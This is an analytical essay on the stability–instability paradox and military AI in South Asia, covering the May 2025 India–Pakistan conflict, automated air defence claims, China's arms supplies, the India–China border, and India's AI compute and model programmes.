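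Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, repeated the analysis with methods they considered more suitable, including a control for how much each pair of states had fought before. They found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war with each other, whereas earlier work had implied they were some 2.7 million times less likely. Such pairs were also neither more nor less prone to low-level conflict. Pairs with only one nuclear state had more minor clashes but no more wars. Bell and Miller attributed the extra clashes to nuclear states taking on wider interests, rather than to weak states relying on nuclear weapons for protection.

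The figure of 2.7 million should have raised suspicion anyway, since it probably reflects how few cases there are. Bailo and Goldsmith assembled data on 14,566 pairs of states from 1954 to 2010. Only 44 of these pairs ever had nuclear weapons on both sides, and they account for 1,115 of the 566,221 yearly observations. More than half of the 44, including France and Britain, had no conflict at all. The non-nuclear pairs that serve as a baseline are mostly pairs like Tanzania and Turkey. With so few relevant cases, a finding of "no significant effect" is also weak evidence that there is no effect.

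The study instead uses a method called synthetic control. For each nuclear rivalry, it combines other pairs of states into an artificial twin whose record of conflict matches the real pair's up to the year both rivals first had the bomb. If the real pair then fights more than its twin, nuclear weapons may be the reason. The twin for India and Pakistan is 57% Egypt–Israel and 32% Greece–Turkey, and nearly all the rest is Nicaragua–Costa Rica. The study dates Pakistan's nuclear capability to 1990, and after that year the real pair became clearly more violent than its twin.

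India and China showed no such jump after 1988. Nor did the United States and North Korea after 2006, although only four years of data were available for them. So the paradox held in one of the three cases, India and Pakistan, which is the case that made the theory popular in South Asia. Even there, the insurgency in Kashmir took off at the end of the 1980s, partly in reaction to rigged elections and decades of Indian misrule, so a comparison of the years before and after 1990 would capture the effects of both the insurgency and the bomb.

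Bailo and Goldsmith also checked whether the paradox holds only under certain conditions. Drawing on a model by Robert Powell, they expected more conflict where the weaker state cares more about the dispute, as Pakistan does about Kashmir, and less where neither side cares very much, which they judged to be true of the Indian–Chinese border. This fits the two Asian pairs but not North Korea, which is far weaker than the United States and has more at stake.

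### A worked illustration

Some invented numbers illustrate the arithmetic behind the paradox. Suppose a state starts a limited fight whenever its gain exceeds the chance of total war multiplied by the harm total war would do, and that the gain is worth 15.

| Situation | Chance of total war | Cost of total war | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total war is bad and fairly likely | 20% | 100 | 20 | The state holds back |
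| Total war is ruinous and very unlikely | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | The state fights |
| Fast automated systems raise the true chance, but leaders still believe 1% | 3% | 1,000 | 30 (leaders expect 10) | The state fights when it should not |

Total war is ten times worse in the second row than in the first but twenty times less likely, so it deters less. In the third row the gain and the cost are unchanged, but the leaders misjudge the risk. With a cost of 1,000, the break-even chance of total war is 1.5%. The leaders' mistake matters only if the true chance is above 1.5% and they believe it is below, but no government can estimate such a chance to within a percentage point.

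The sum leaves out the opponent's calculation, which Kapur's argument includes. Pakistan can attack because India calculates that invading would carry a high risk, even if the risk in Pakistan's own calculation is low.

### AI in conventional forces

The third row is roughly the position of *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024), which argues that AI in conventional forces makes unintended nuclear escalation more likely. The paper covers near-future military AI, such as drone swarms and decision-support systems, not a race to superintelligence.

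Johnson takes two models of the paradox from the political scientist Christopher Watterson. In the red-line model, both sides fear nuclear war so much that small fights carry almost no risk of it. In the brinkmanship model, small fights always carry some risk, and states exploit that risk to win concessions. Johnson lists Kapur's later book under the first model, although its argument about Pakistan fits the second better. Johnson argues that AI weakens the red-line model because it leaves less time to think, adds to the confusion of fast operations, and creates new ways for people and machines to misread each other. Better systems may not help. Johnson quotes Jervis's remark that better brakes would not make the game of chicken safer, since the drivers would only go faster.

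The evidence consists of two fictional wars over Taiwan, both set in 2030:

- In the first, a Taiwanese coast guard boat sinks a Chinese drone vessel. An American decision-support system and its Chinese counterpart then react to each other's warnings, and 85 minutes after the collision the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike.
- In the second, Chinese drones that have lost contact with their controllers cripple an American aircraft carrier. The United States bombs the base of China's missile submarines, and China eventually explodes a nuclear device high above the Pacific near Hawaii as a warning.

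Johnson presents these stories as illustrations, not predictions. They show that such a chain of events is conceivable, but not how likely it is, because Johnson chose every step. The first story also assumes that both governments have already put barely tested AI into their strategic command networks, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. Neither story involves India or Pakistan, though the helicopter lost in 2019 shows that air defences can misidentify a target under pressure even without AI. India and Pakistan fought with drones in May 2025, after Johnson wrote, and that conflict is a better test than either story.

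*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, accepts that faster conventional war could be dangerous. A government that expects to lose very quickly may decide to launch its nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or give local commanders advance authority to fire them. But the article argues that the evidence for an empirical judgement does not yet exist, and that armed forces have reasons for caution, because they want systems that work and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Its main prediction is that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack will take fewer risks with AI than states that are not. Applied to South Asia, this would make Pakistan the main concern if better Indian surveillance ever left it unsure that its mobile missiles would survive an attack.

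Speed could reduce the danger in one respect, because a shorter war leaves less time for something to go wrong. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* presents a formal model of conventional wars that may turn nuclear by accident, in which military strength affects how long a war lasts as well as who wins. If AI made each hour of fighting riskier but ended the fighting sooner, the total risk could rise or fall.

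### Restraint on frontier AI

The second way of applying the paradox to AI is to conjecture that if the United States and China held back each other's most dangerous frontier projects in the race towards superintelligence, their rivalry might shift to the kind of military AI that armies already use, in drones, cyber operations and targeting software. Johnson's argument does not depend on this conjecture, since it would hold even if nobody restrained frontier AI.

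There is no direct evidence for the conjecture, because the restraint does not exist yet. The nearest parallel is nuclear deterrence. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue that earlier statistical studies gave mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict. Using a new measure of indirect conflict, they find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to fight this way. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, a podcast episode based on the study, gives proxy wars, covert action and cyber operations as examples of such conflict. Pakistan's support for insurgents in Kashmir is an obvious case.

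The parallel is loose, however, because nuclear rivals avoid direct war for fear of being destroyed, and a pause in training AI models would create no such fear. Competition could shift elsewhere only if money and engineers moved to whatever the deal still allowed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 may be a better precedent. It limited battleships, and the signatories then competed to build heavy cruisers of the largest size it permitted.

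A rival's progress in AI is also hard to observe, so a frontier AI deal probably would not make anyone feel safe enough to take more risks elsewhere. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point contrasts this difficulty with the first Soviet nuclear test, which American and British aircraft confirmed by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Two governments that could not be sure the deal was holding would lack the confidence that the paradox requires.

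The conjecture barely applies to India and Pakistan. Neither is close to building superintelligence, so a ban would free few engineers for other work. If they bought more military drones after a US–China deal, that would be weak evidence for the conjecture, because both were already buying them before any such deal was in prospect.

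## The India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025 and the military AI gap

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, mostly with missiles, drones and artillery. In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), the political scientist Christopher Clary writes that India had never before fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, Pakistan had never fired conventional ballistic missiles at India, and neither had attacked the other with drones on this scale. The Indian army later said that AI had helped it find targets, referring to military software already in service. There is no sign that frontier models played any part.

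### Four days in May

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians in a meadow near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Many witnesses said the gunmen had singled out Hindu men. The Resistance Front, a fairly new militant group, claimed the attack and then withdrew the claim. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India then suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the region's rivers between the two countries, and spent two weeks preparing a military response that it called Operation Sindoor.

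Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to militants. Most were in or near Kashmir, where the army used artillery and drones. The air force fired at Muridke and Bahawalpur, deep in Pakistani Punjab, which had been associated with Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed for decades. India did not attack Pakistan's air defences. Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, thinks India probably held back to keep the attack looking limited, and that this exposed its aircraft to intact defences. Pakistan appears to have shot down at least two Indian aircraft within hours.

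On the next two nights Pakistan sent waves of drones into India. Ladwig cites an estimate of more than 300 in the first wave and about 600 in the second, with cheap decoys hiding a smaller number of armed drones. The raids also tempted Indian crews to switch on their radars, which would have let Pakistan map the radars' positions. India responded with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones, which circle over an area and dive on radars, and said it had knocked out an air-defence radar at Lahore.

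The heaviest exchange came on the night of 9–10 May. India hit at least 11 military sites, including the Nur Khan air base, close enough to Islamabad for the blasts to wake people there. Pakistan fired Fatah ballistic missiles and larger Turkish drones. Early that morning Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but three hours later the defence minister said none was scheduled. American diplomats carried messages between the capitals, and that afternoon the two armies' directors of military operations agreed over their hotline to stop. Firing along the Line of Control had killed more than 50 people, possibly most of the conflict's dead.

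Both governments declared victory, and they still disagree about much of what happened.

| Disputed point | India's account | Pakistan's account | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the strikes of 7 May | More than 100 terrorists | 40 civilians | Pakistan had ample warning, so large numbers of militants were probably not there |
| Indian aircraft lost on 7 May | No figure given; no pilots lost | Six shot down | At least two losses, perhaps four |
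| Drone raids on 7–9 May | Several hundred attacks | Denied until the last night | Video and debris support India |
| Pakistani strikes on 10 May | Limited damage at four sites | Major damage at 15 air bases | Satellite images show no clear damage |

The evidence at least partly favours Pakistan's account of the aircraft losses, and it favours India's on most other disputed points. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* goes further than Clary and states flatly that India lost four jets: a Rafale, a Mirage, a MiG-29 and a Sukhoi 30.

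In August 2025, General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, said that governments are readier to use force because short conflicts can now achieve political aims and precise strikes lower the cost of war (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2025). His argument resembles the stability–instability paradox as the stronger side would describe it. The Week's *Evolution of India's defence* (2026) found a year later that neither country treated the episode as finished.

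### Automated air defence

India's best evidence for the value of automation is its air defence, which relied on two networks. The air force's Integrated Air Command and Control System covers the whole country, and the army's Akashteer connects gun and missile crews nearer the front. According to the trade journal DefStrat, the army had fielded more than 100 of a planned 455 Akashteer units by early 2025.

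Software merged data from radars, cameras, listening equipment and civilian drone reports into a single live map of the sky. According to DefStrat, the air force's network allocated threats, suggested which interceptor to use and enabled automated permission to fire. Because crews shared this map, they could leave their own radars off much of the time, which made them harder for Pakistan to find. Ladwig credits this discipline, and the links between the parts of the system, more than any single missile system. Jamming and upgraded old anti-aircraft guns brought down many of the small drones.

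Automation of this kind is older than modern AI. The American SAGE network used computers to merge radar tracks and steer interceptors in the late 1950s. The Indian networks may well use machine learning, but their success doesn't show that it helped.

Official and press accounts went well beyond the evidence. The Week's *Akashteer, India's automated air defence control and reporting system, redefines modern warfare* (2025) reported that the system had neutralised every inbound projectile. That cannot be right, because Indian officials had acknowledged on 10 May that drones had damaged four sites. In a government release, Kumar, Kataria and Rane wrote that Akashteer "strikes faster than anything fielded globally", but they gave no comparison that anyone could check. The defences still did well. Pakistan's missiles carried warheads large enough to leave marks visible from space, and the lack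 of such marks suggests that most of the missiles missed or were intercepted.

### The army's 94 per cent

The most specific claim about AI comes from Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian army's information systems during the conflict. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* reports his account to journalists that the army gave software 26 years of data on the Pakistani military, along with live feeds, and that the software predicted with "94 percent accuracy" where a particular gun or missile unit would be along the border. According to the online magazine South Asian Voices, the historical data covered radio emissions, sensor signatures, equipment locations and the movements of army units.

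Sahni said the army had combined 23 applications to follow the battle and assess damage. One of them predicted wind and weather 48 hours ahead for long-range artillery. He also said that a human stayed in the loop, and that a military language model would be ready in about six months.

The 94% figure is ambiguous. It could mean that 94 of every 100 positions the software marked held a gun, in which case 200 marked positions would include about 12 mistakes. It could also mean that the software found 94 of every 100 guns, in which case it might have marked any number of empty fields as well. The figure's meaning also depends on how close a prediction had to be to count as correct and how old the data was. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) translates the figure into one potentially wrong strike in seventeen. That assumes the army fired at every marked position without checking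 it in some other way, which the human in the loop is supposed to prevent.

The software probably mattered only to part of the fighting. India already knew where Muridke and Bahawalpur were, and air bases are fixed targets. A tool that locates guns would have helped mainly in the artillery duel along the Line of Control. Sahni was responsible for these systems and described them in some detail, so it is reasonable to accept that the army used them, but how much difference they made is unproven.

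### Pakistan's network, and the fakes

Pakistan's success on the first night seems to have come from networking, whether or not AI was involved. Its officials credited a better understanding of the electromagnetic environment. Ladwig describes how an early-warning aircraft well behind the front could have tracked the target and sent updates over a data link to a missile already in flight, while the fighter that fired it kept its radar off. The Indian pilot might then have had no warning until the last stage of the missile's flight. Ladwig's account is a reconstruction, and a retired Indian general thinks ground-based missiles more likely caused any losses.

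South Asian Voices found much less public detail about Pakistan's use of AI in operations than about India's. The Jerusalem Post's suggestion that AI had a "central and openly declared role on both sides" is therefore too strong in Pakistan's case.

AI also contributed to the false reports that spread during the fighting. Nazir and Imtiaz write that on 10 May, synthetic audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. Their source is the web magazine Modern Diplomacy, so the story needs better confirmation. Other falsehoods did not involve AI. Social media users passed off a 2015 video as footage of an Indian strike on a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, which the Indian Air Force denied attacking. Pakistan's chief military spokesman claimed that six Indian missiles had landed in the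 Indian state of Punjab, but Clary found no evidence for this.

ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* reports a SIPRI warning that disinformation and strikes on nuclear-related military sites brought the conflict close to a nuclear crisis. Ladwig thinks false reports made it harder for outsiders to manage the crisis. Neither he nor Clary describes a case in which a fake changed a commander's decision.

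### Two military AI programmes

India has the larger and older programme. In 2019 it set up a Defence AI Council under the defence minister and a separate Project Agency that encourages the armed forces to adopt AI, according to Sahar Khan's *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (2026). A government laboratory, the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, builds command networks and robots for the armed forces. India has also placed 140 AI-based surveillance systems along its borders with Pakistan and China, and received its first swarming drones in 2023, according to Mirza and Mujahid's *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan* (2025). After the conflict the Indian military adopted a roadmap for using more such tools in operations.

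Pakistan's air force opened a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020, according to Mirza and Mujahid, or in 2022, according to South Asian Voices. The army set up a centre for emerging technologies inside its cyber command in 2022. In February 2026 the air force held an exercise called Golden Eagle, which Khan describes as centred on AI-enabled, networked operations. Crewed aircraft worked with strike drones and loitering munitions under simulated heavy interference. Exercises show what a service wants to be able to do, and its abilities in a war may fall short of that.

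The spending figures in circulation are a poor guide to the military AI gap because neither is a military budget. Mirza and Mujahid mention $1.25 billion that India announced for AI projects in 2024 and about $1.67 million for a Pakistani robotics centre founded in 2018, a ratio of roughly 750 to one. The Indian sum is for a national programme, while the Pakistani one is for a group of university laboratories.

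India almost certainly leads Pakistan in domestically developed software, but that did not prevent its losses on 7 May, when it faced a Pakistani air force that had imported much of its equipment as a working system.

### What China supplies

About four-fifths of Pakistan's weapons come from China. Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, India's deputy army chief, put the Chinese share of Pakistan's military hardware at 81%, and The Caravan's *The Dragon in the Room* (2026) gives nearly 80% for recent arms imports. The parts that matter most for a networked air war are these:

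- **Aircraft.** Pakistan is the only foreign operator of the J-10CE fighter. It also flies the JF-17, which belongs to the same family of Chinese-origin equipment.
- **Missiles.** Fighters carry the long-range PL-15, and HQ-9 batteries defend against aircraft from the ground.
- **Sensors and data links.** 莊 and 劉, in *A Preliminary Study on China's Military Assistance to Pakistan*, a Taiwanese naval paper, list ZDK-03 early-warning aircraft and the data links that connect them to fighters.
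- **Drones.** Pakistan uses the Chinese CH-4.

The Belfer Center notes that China now sells weapons, information sharing and data networks as a complete package that costs less than Western equipment. A customer could get new AI functions as upgrades, without developing them. But Pakistan's network also includes Swedish Erieye early-warning aircraft, which may have guided the missiles on 7 May.

Chinese engineers were in Pakistan during the fighting. China confirmed this a year later, when its state broadcaster interviewed the aircraft engineer Zhang Heng (Choi and Zhang, *China confirms it helped Pakistan's air force during war with India*). According to The Pioneer's *China admits backing Pakistan during conflict with India*, the engineers worked through air-raid sirens and heat of nearly 50°C to keep the aircraft at "full combat potential". India's foreign ministry replied that this only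 corroborated what was already known. The Asia Society's *PLA Watch #21* (2026) takes the episode as a sign that China is starting to export combat support as well as hardware.

India's more serious accusation is that China passed live intelligence to Pakistan. Singh made it in a July 2025 speech quoted in The Week's *China used India-Pak conflict as 'live lab'* (2025). He said that during talks between the two countries' directors of military operations, the Pakistani side remarked that a particular Indian weapon was primed for action and asked India to pull it back. Singh concluded that Pakistan "was getting live inputs from China". The Hitavada's *China used India-Pak conflict as live lab* also reports his suggestion that China had been using satellites to watch Indian deployments.

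Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, called the remarks "irresponsible and incorrect" and a "shoddy attempt" to belittle his country's forces, according to Dawn's *Army chief, Beijing rebuff India's claim of military support*. Beijing's response was milder and stopped short of a denial. Telangana Today's *Indian Army's Deputy Chief's 'live-lab' jibe* (2025) reports that foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she did not know the specifics, and that defence cooperation between China and Pakistan is normal and targets no third party.

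Singh's inference is plausible but weak. Pakistan could have learned of the weapon from its own radars, an informant or a commercial satellite company. Eastern Eye's *Pakistan rejects claim of China's role in border clash* notes that Singh did not explain how India knew, and that Chauhan had pointed out that anyone could buy commercial satellite imagery. The Wire reports that almost a year later, after leaving office, Chauhan still treated the alleged sharing of targeting data as speculation, though he did not rule it out. Ladwig found no independent confirmation. The engineers' interview doesn't settle the question, because maintaining a fighter is different from supplying its pilot with targeting data.

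Turkey supplied many of the drones that Pakistan sent into India. Indian officials identified the small armed Songar among them, and debris of the larger Yiha-III was widespread on 10 May. Pakistan also has the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. India's Harpy, Harop and Heron drones are Israeli, its SCALP cruise missiles are European, and it developed the BrahMos cruise missile with Russia. India has so many suppliers that any one of them would find it hard to restrain. China has more influence over Pakistan, if it chooses to use it.

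So far China seems to be supplying more. Asia Society mentions the recent delivery of a Hangor-class submarine. In May 2026 The Caravan reported that Pakistan could receive its first J-35 stealth fighters by the end of the year. Prabhasakshi's *बार-बार हार कर भी नहीं सुधरा Pakistan!* (2026), published on 10 November, cites intelligence reports that a first batch of a different stealth fighter, the J-20, could arrive in January or February 2027. Neither fighter delivery is confirmed. Hindustan Times' *Pakistan's military build-up and the strategic test facing India* (2026) argued the same week that India still has the military advantage but must keep modernising to preserve it.

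### Who is racing whom

Mirza and Mujahid argue that India leads an arms race in military AI and forces Pakistan to follow. They explain this with the security dilemma, in which one state arms for its own safety, its neighbour feels less safe and arms in turn, and both end up worse off. Much of the evidence fits their argument. India built its main institutions first, and Khan says Pakistan's army invests in AI mainly to counter India's growing technological advantage.

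The theory fits less well than the facts do, because one of Mirza and Mujahid's preconditions for a security dilemma is that neither side means the other harm. India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since 1947, and Pakistan wants to change the border there, so some of their fear of each other is justified. Reassurance about AI would not remove that part of the rivalry. The word "forces" is also too strong, since Pakistan could answer better Indian targeting with decoys and dispersal, which need little AI.

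Indian officials tend to measure their forces against China as well as Pakistan. Sahni spoke of a dual challenge from the west and the north, and The Week lists a possible two-front war among the gaps that the conflict exposed. The clearest evidence is SIPRI's finding, quoted in The News, that India's nuclear modernisation increasingly aims at weapons able to reach all of China. There is less evidence that India chooses its military AI with China in mind, though it probably does, since China is the stronger neighbour.

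Both accounts can be true. Pakistan has to plan for what India could do with its software, regardless of why India bought it. This is an example of the strategic chain, complicated by the fact that India arms against China while China arms Pakistan. If India slowed down because of Pakistan, it would fall further behind China. A Chinese decision to export fewer networked weapons would matter much more to India than a US–China deal on superintelligence.

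### Four routes to escalation

Khan is concerned with how AI in conventional forces could push a crisis further than either government intended, and with the limited guardrails that might prevent this. She doesn't argue that AI will start a nuclear war by itself, and neither country has signalled support for letting AI decide on nuclear use.

One route is speed. Automated air defence and AI-assisted targeting shorten the time between detection and action, and a commander may have seconds to verify a threat. In May 2025, air-defence crews may have had that little time, but their political leaders had much longer. India waited 15 days before it struck, and the ceasefire took several hours of telephone calls. These events don't support the claim, made in a January 2026 South Asian Voices article, that AI-enabled systems almost entirely bypass verification and political deliberation. Faster systems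 could still make it harder for those leaders to stay in control, by confronting them with losses that the public expects them to avenge.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, could make the speed more dangerous. Khan says a misread radar track, a faked signal or a drone swarm could create a false picture that someone acts on before checking. Pakistan used decoy drones to try to confuse Indian defences in much this way. Clary allows that friendly fire may have caused some of India's aircraft losses, but he has no evidence that software was to blame.

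Khan also worries that better surveillance makes it easier to track mobile forces, which survive by moving, and so adds to the pressure to use missiles before losing them. An Indian general has publicly claimed 94% accuracy in locating Pakistani guns and missile units. If Pakistani planners believe him, the claim may add to that pressure even if it is exaggerated. South Asian Voices points out that rocket, artillery and missile systems can have similar signatures. If India mistook a nuclear-capable launcher for ordinary artillery and hit it, Pakistan might think that India had begun to destroy its nuclear forces.

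The strike on Nur Khan shows how that misunderstanding could arise without AI. The base is just over a mile from the organisation that plans for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. In a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld, Pakistan's foreign minister said the attack "left us with no option but to retaliate". There is no evidence that India was aiming at anything nuclear. SIPRI, quoted in The Tribune, judged that both sides deliberately kept the conflict conventional but that rapid, unexpected escalation remains a serious concern.

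Unclear attribution is the route with the most support from the events of May 2025. Drones are hard to trace when their launch site is uncertain, and harder still when militants may be flying them. Pakistan denied sending any on the night of 7–8 May. India considered its strikes on Pakistani radars the next morning a measured reply, but the Pakistani public saw an unprovoked attack, and the military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Pakistan's commanders presumably knew whether they had sent drones, but Khan fears a case in which neither government sent the drone, nobody knows who did, and automated defences respond to it. Drones now cross the border routinely, so there will be many opportunities for such a mistake.

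## India and China: a disputed border and an uneven AI competition

India also has a disputed border with China, where soldiers have recently fought with clubs and stones rather than missiles. Military AI already in service has played a smaller part there than it did against Pakistan in May 2025. The two countries differ far more in general-purpose AI. Chinese laboratories train models close to the frontier, while India is still building its first large models. Of the two, only China could plausibly take part in a race to superintelligence, and its rival would be the United States.

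### From Galwan to Arunachal Pradesh

India and China have never agreed where their border runs. Their troops patrol a Line of Actual Control that each side places differently in several areas. On the night of 15 June 2020 they fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley, in Ladakh, at the western end of the line. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China acknowledged four deaths. *Geopolitical ‘Entanglements’ and the China–India–Pakistan Nuclear Trilemma* (Lou, 2023) describes these as the first military casualties between the two countries since 1975.

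Each government then sent tens of thousands of extra troops to Ladakh, along with tanks and artillery, and built the roads and shelters to keep them there through the winter. Commanders slowly negotiated the separation of their troops. In October 2024 India announced an arrangement for Depsang and Demchok, the last two places where troops were still blocking each other's patrols. Soldiers took down temporary posts and resumed patrols. The arrangement made another brawl in Ladakh less likely, but most of the reinforcements stayed within reach of the border.

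Friction has since moved to the eastern end of the border, in Arunachal Pradesh, which India governs and China claims as Zangnan. Residents had been seeing Chinese troops and graffiti there since July 2026, according to *India-China Military Talks Focus On Arunachal Tensions* (Bhattacharjya, 2026). In August the two governments agreed to add two military hotlines and two meeting points for generals, China's state-run Global Times reported in *China-India border situation ‘remains generally stable’* (Li, 2026). Senior commanders from the eastern sector met for the first time on 6 and 7 September, according to *India, China held talks in eastern sector recently* (Prokerala, 2026). Xi arrived in New Delhi for a summit a few days later.

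*India and China Hold the Line* (Deshpande) describes the row that followed in October, when the outgoing head of India's border police, Shatrujeet Singh Kapur, said publicly that face-offs were still happening at several places. India's foreign ministry blamed Chinese patrols for leaving their usual routes, and China replied that its troops kept to the agreements. Arunachal's chief minister, Pema Khandu, was more relaxed, telling reporters that patrols from both sides sometimes cross because China does not accept the McMahon Line, the boundary that British India drew in 1914 (Sultan, 2026, *Arunachal CM calls India-China border face-offs ‘transgression, not intrusion’*). A retired general who once commanded troops there said in an interview that face-offs were nothing new (Rana, 2026, *‘Face-offs with pla not new, but we must be alert’*).

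By late November the commanders had finished another round of talks. One of Bhattacharjya's sources said that "de-escalation was visible", and China's defence ministry called the border generally stable. India still had a heavy deployment there.

### Drones and surveillance in the mountains

India and China both use drones to watch the border. India flies Israeli Herons over Ladakh. It ordered small Indian-made SWITCH drones for high-altitude surveillance in 2021, and agreed in October 2024 to buy 31 long-endurance MQ-9B drones from the United States for its army, navy and air force. Commercial satellite images from December 2022 showed a Chinese WZ-7 reconnaissance drone at Bangda air base in Tibet, about 150 kilometres from Arunachal Pradesh.

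Drones also carry supplies, which may be their most practical use at posts where thin air limits helicopters and soldiers otherwise depend on porters and mules. In 2020 Chinese state media showed drones delivering hot meals to troops on the plateau. The Indian army has bought cargo drones for similar work.

It is unclear how much of this is AI. A drone can fly a set route and film a valley without machine learning, but software that picks out moving figures in the film would count as AI. Some of the AI-based surveillance systems that Mirza and Mujahid counted are on this border, and China probably has its own, but there is little public evidence of what either country's systems do there.

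If Khandu is right that patrols from both sides routinely stray, a system that flags every crossing would mostly flag harmless ones. It could still give early warning of a large movement, which India would have wanted in 2020. The danger of machines acting faster than commanders can control them is smaller than on the Pakistani front, at least while confrontations consist of patrols blocking each other on foot.

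The border police chief said that India could not match China's conventional forces and would do better to develop options such as drones. Deshpande objects that numbers matter less in Arunachal's ravines and thick vegetation, and an analyst quoted by Bhattacharjya thinks India has the advantage in that terrain. Their views are compatible with the chief's, since an army can be strong in this terrain and still lose a long war. The chief's remark shows that at least one senior official sees drones as a way to counter China, though he ran a paramilitary police force and was about to leave it.

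### India's chips and models beside China's

The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, about $1.25 billion when India announced it in 2024. Much of its work is making computing cheaper. Private companies buy graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most widely used for AI, and rent them to approved users at a government-funded discount. In the first round, ten companies agreed to supply 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 Nvidia H100s, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Four more companies joined in the second round, and the latest round is meant to add 10,000 chips.

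China has far more AI computing capacity. Its industry ministry put the total at 788 exaflops in mid-2025, one exaflop being 10^18 operations a second. If every chip in India's first round performed like an H100, they would provide about 18 exaflops, so the Chinese figure is more than 40 times as large. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the Chinese figure covers the whole country, including older chips and underused data centres, while the Indian figure leaves out everything that companies bought without state support.

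India is having trouble using the GPUs it has. A senior official told Business Standard that there was not enough demand for them in the country, and the government will probably encourage suppliers to rent them to customers anywhere in the world. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the programme had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects by August 2026. The first-round chips alone, running constantly, would provide that many GPU-hours in three weeks.

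DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours. India's approved hours would cover about three such runs if one laboratory had them all, but the laboratory would need many more for the experiments that come before a final run. A shortage of chips is only part of India's problem, because the laboratory would also need people who had trained such a model before.

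The IndiaAI Mission has selected 20 proposals for Indian models: twelve for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight for small language models. The best-known developer is Sarvam, a Bengaluru company that used discounted GPUs to train a 105-billion-parameter model from scratch. Sarvam released a new version on 22 November 2026. *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* (Kanchwala) reports that it averages 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, a tenth of a point behind Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from Google, and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which averages 66.3.

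That is a good result among light, cheap models, a category that includes Google's Flash-Lite and, by Sarvam's description, its own model. A compressed copy of Sarvam's model runs on a single graphics card, which would suit a bank or an army headquarters that wants to keep its data on the premises. Chinese developers compare their models with stronger systems. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 on some coding tests, according to the opinion piece *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026).

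In July, Sarvam announced a model with more than a trillion parameters, trained in India and due within six months. The company intends it to be competitive in coding, cybersecurity and scientific research (Kanchwala, in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*).

Both countries depend to some extent on foreign chips, but China also has domestic suppliers, which India so far lacks. According to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026), India's cabinet approved 1.27 trillion rupees in July 2026 for a second chip programme whose aims include economic growth and national security. This is about twelve times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Of the twelve semiconductor projects India had approved by August, three were in commercial production, and none is likely to make leading AI chips soon.

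### Chinese models on Indian computers

Indian developers can also use Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sarvam began selling access to Chinese models in November 2026. Critics complained that a company founded to build Indian models was straying from its purpose. Pratyush Kumar, one of its founders, answered that many Indian businesses need fast service and data that stays in the country, and that Sarvam had bought the GPUs for this service without government help. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, considered whether India had missed its chance in AI and was cautiously optimistic.

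It is hard to say how many Indian developers use such models, because anyone can download the weights without telling a government. US companies use them too, as Constantin's headline shows. Indian firms also follow Chinese AI for business reasons. *What opportunities does China's AI wave present for Indian software companies?* (Tu, 2026) describes an executive of the Indian-owned software brand ManageEngine touring China in October to study the field and meet customers.

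*Let's make China work for us, securely* defends India's use of Chinese open-weight models on grounds of sovereignty. When an Indian ministry relies on ChatGPT or Claude, each query goes to a company under American jurisdiction. A Chinese open-weight model running on Indian hardware sends nothing to China, so the cheaper choice might also be the more independent one. The argument is right about data and the risk of a sudden cut-off. It is less reassuring about hidden flaws, which someone could have planted during training, and about future access, since India has no claim on the next version if the Chinese developer keeps it private.

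Government agencies have been more cautious than companies. In early 2025, the finance ministry told its staff not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices. Bordoloi (2025), in *GoI afraid of using foreign GenAI in absence of Indian ones?*, wrote that the government trusted no generative AI tool because all of them were foreign. He gave the example of a senior defence official who keeps asking a chatbot about hypersonic missiles. The chatbot's operator could learn something from the questions alone.

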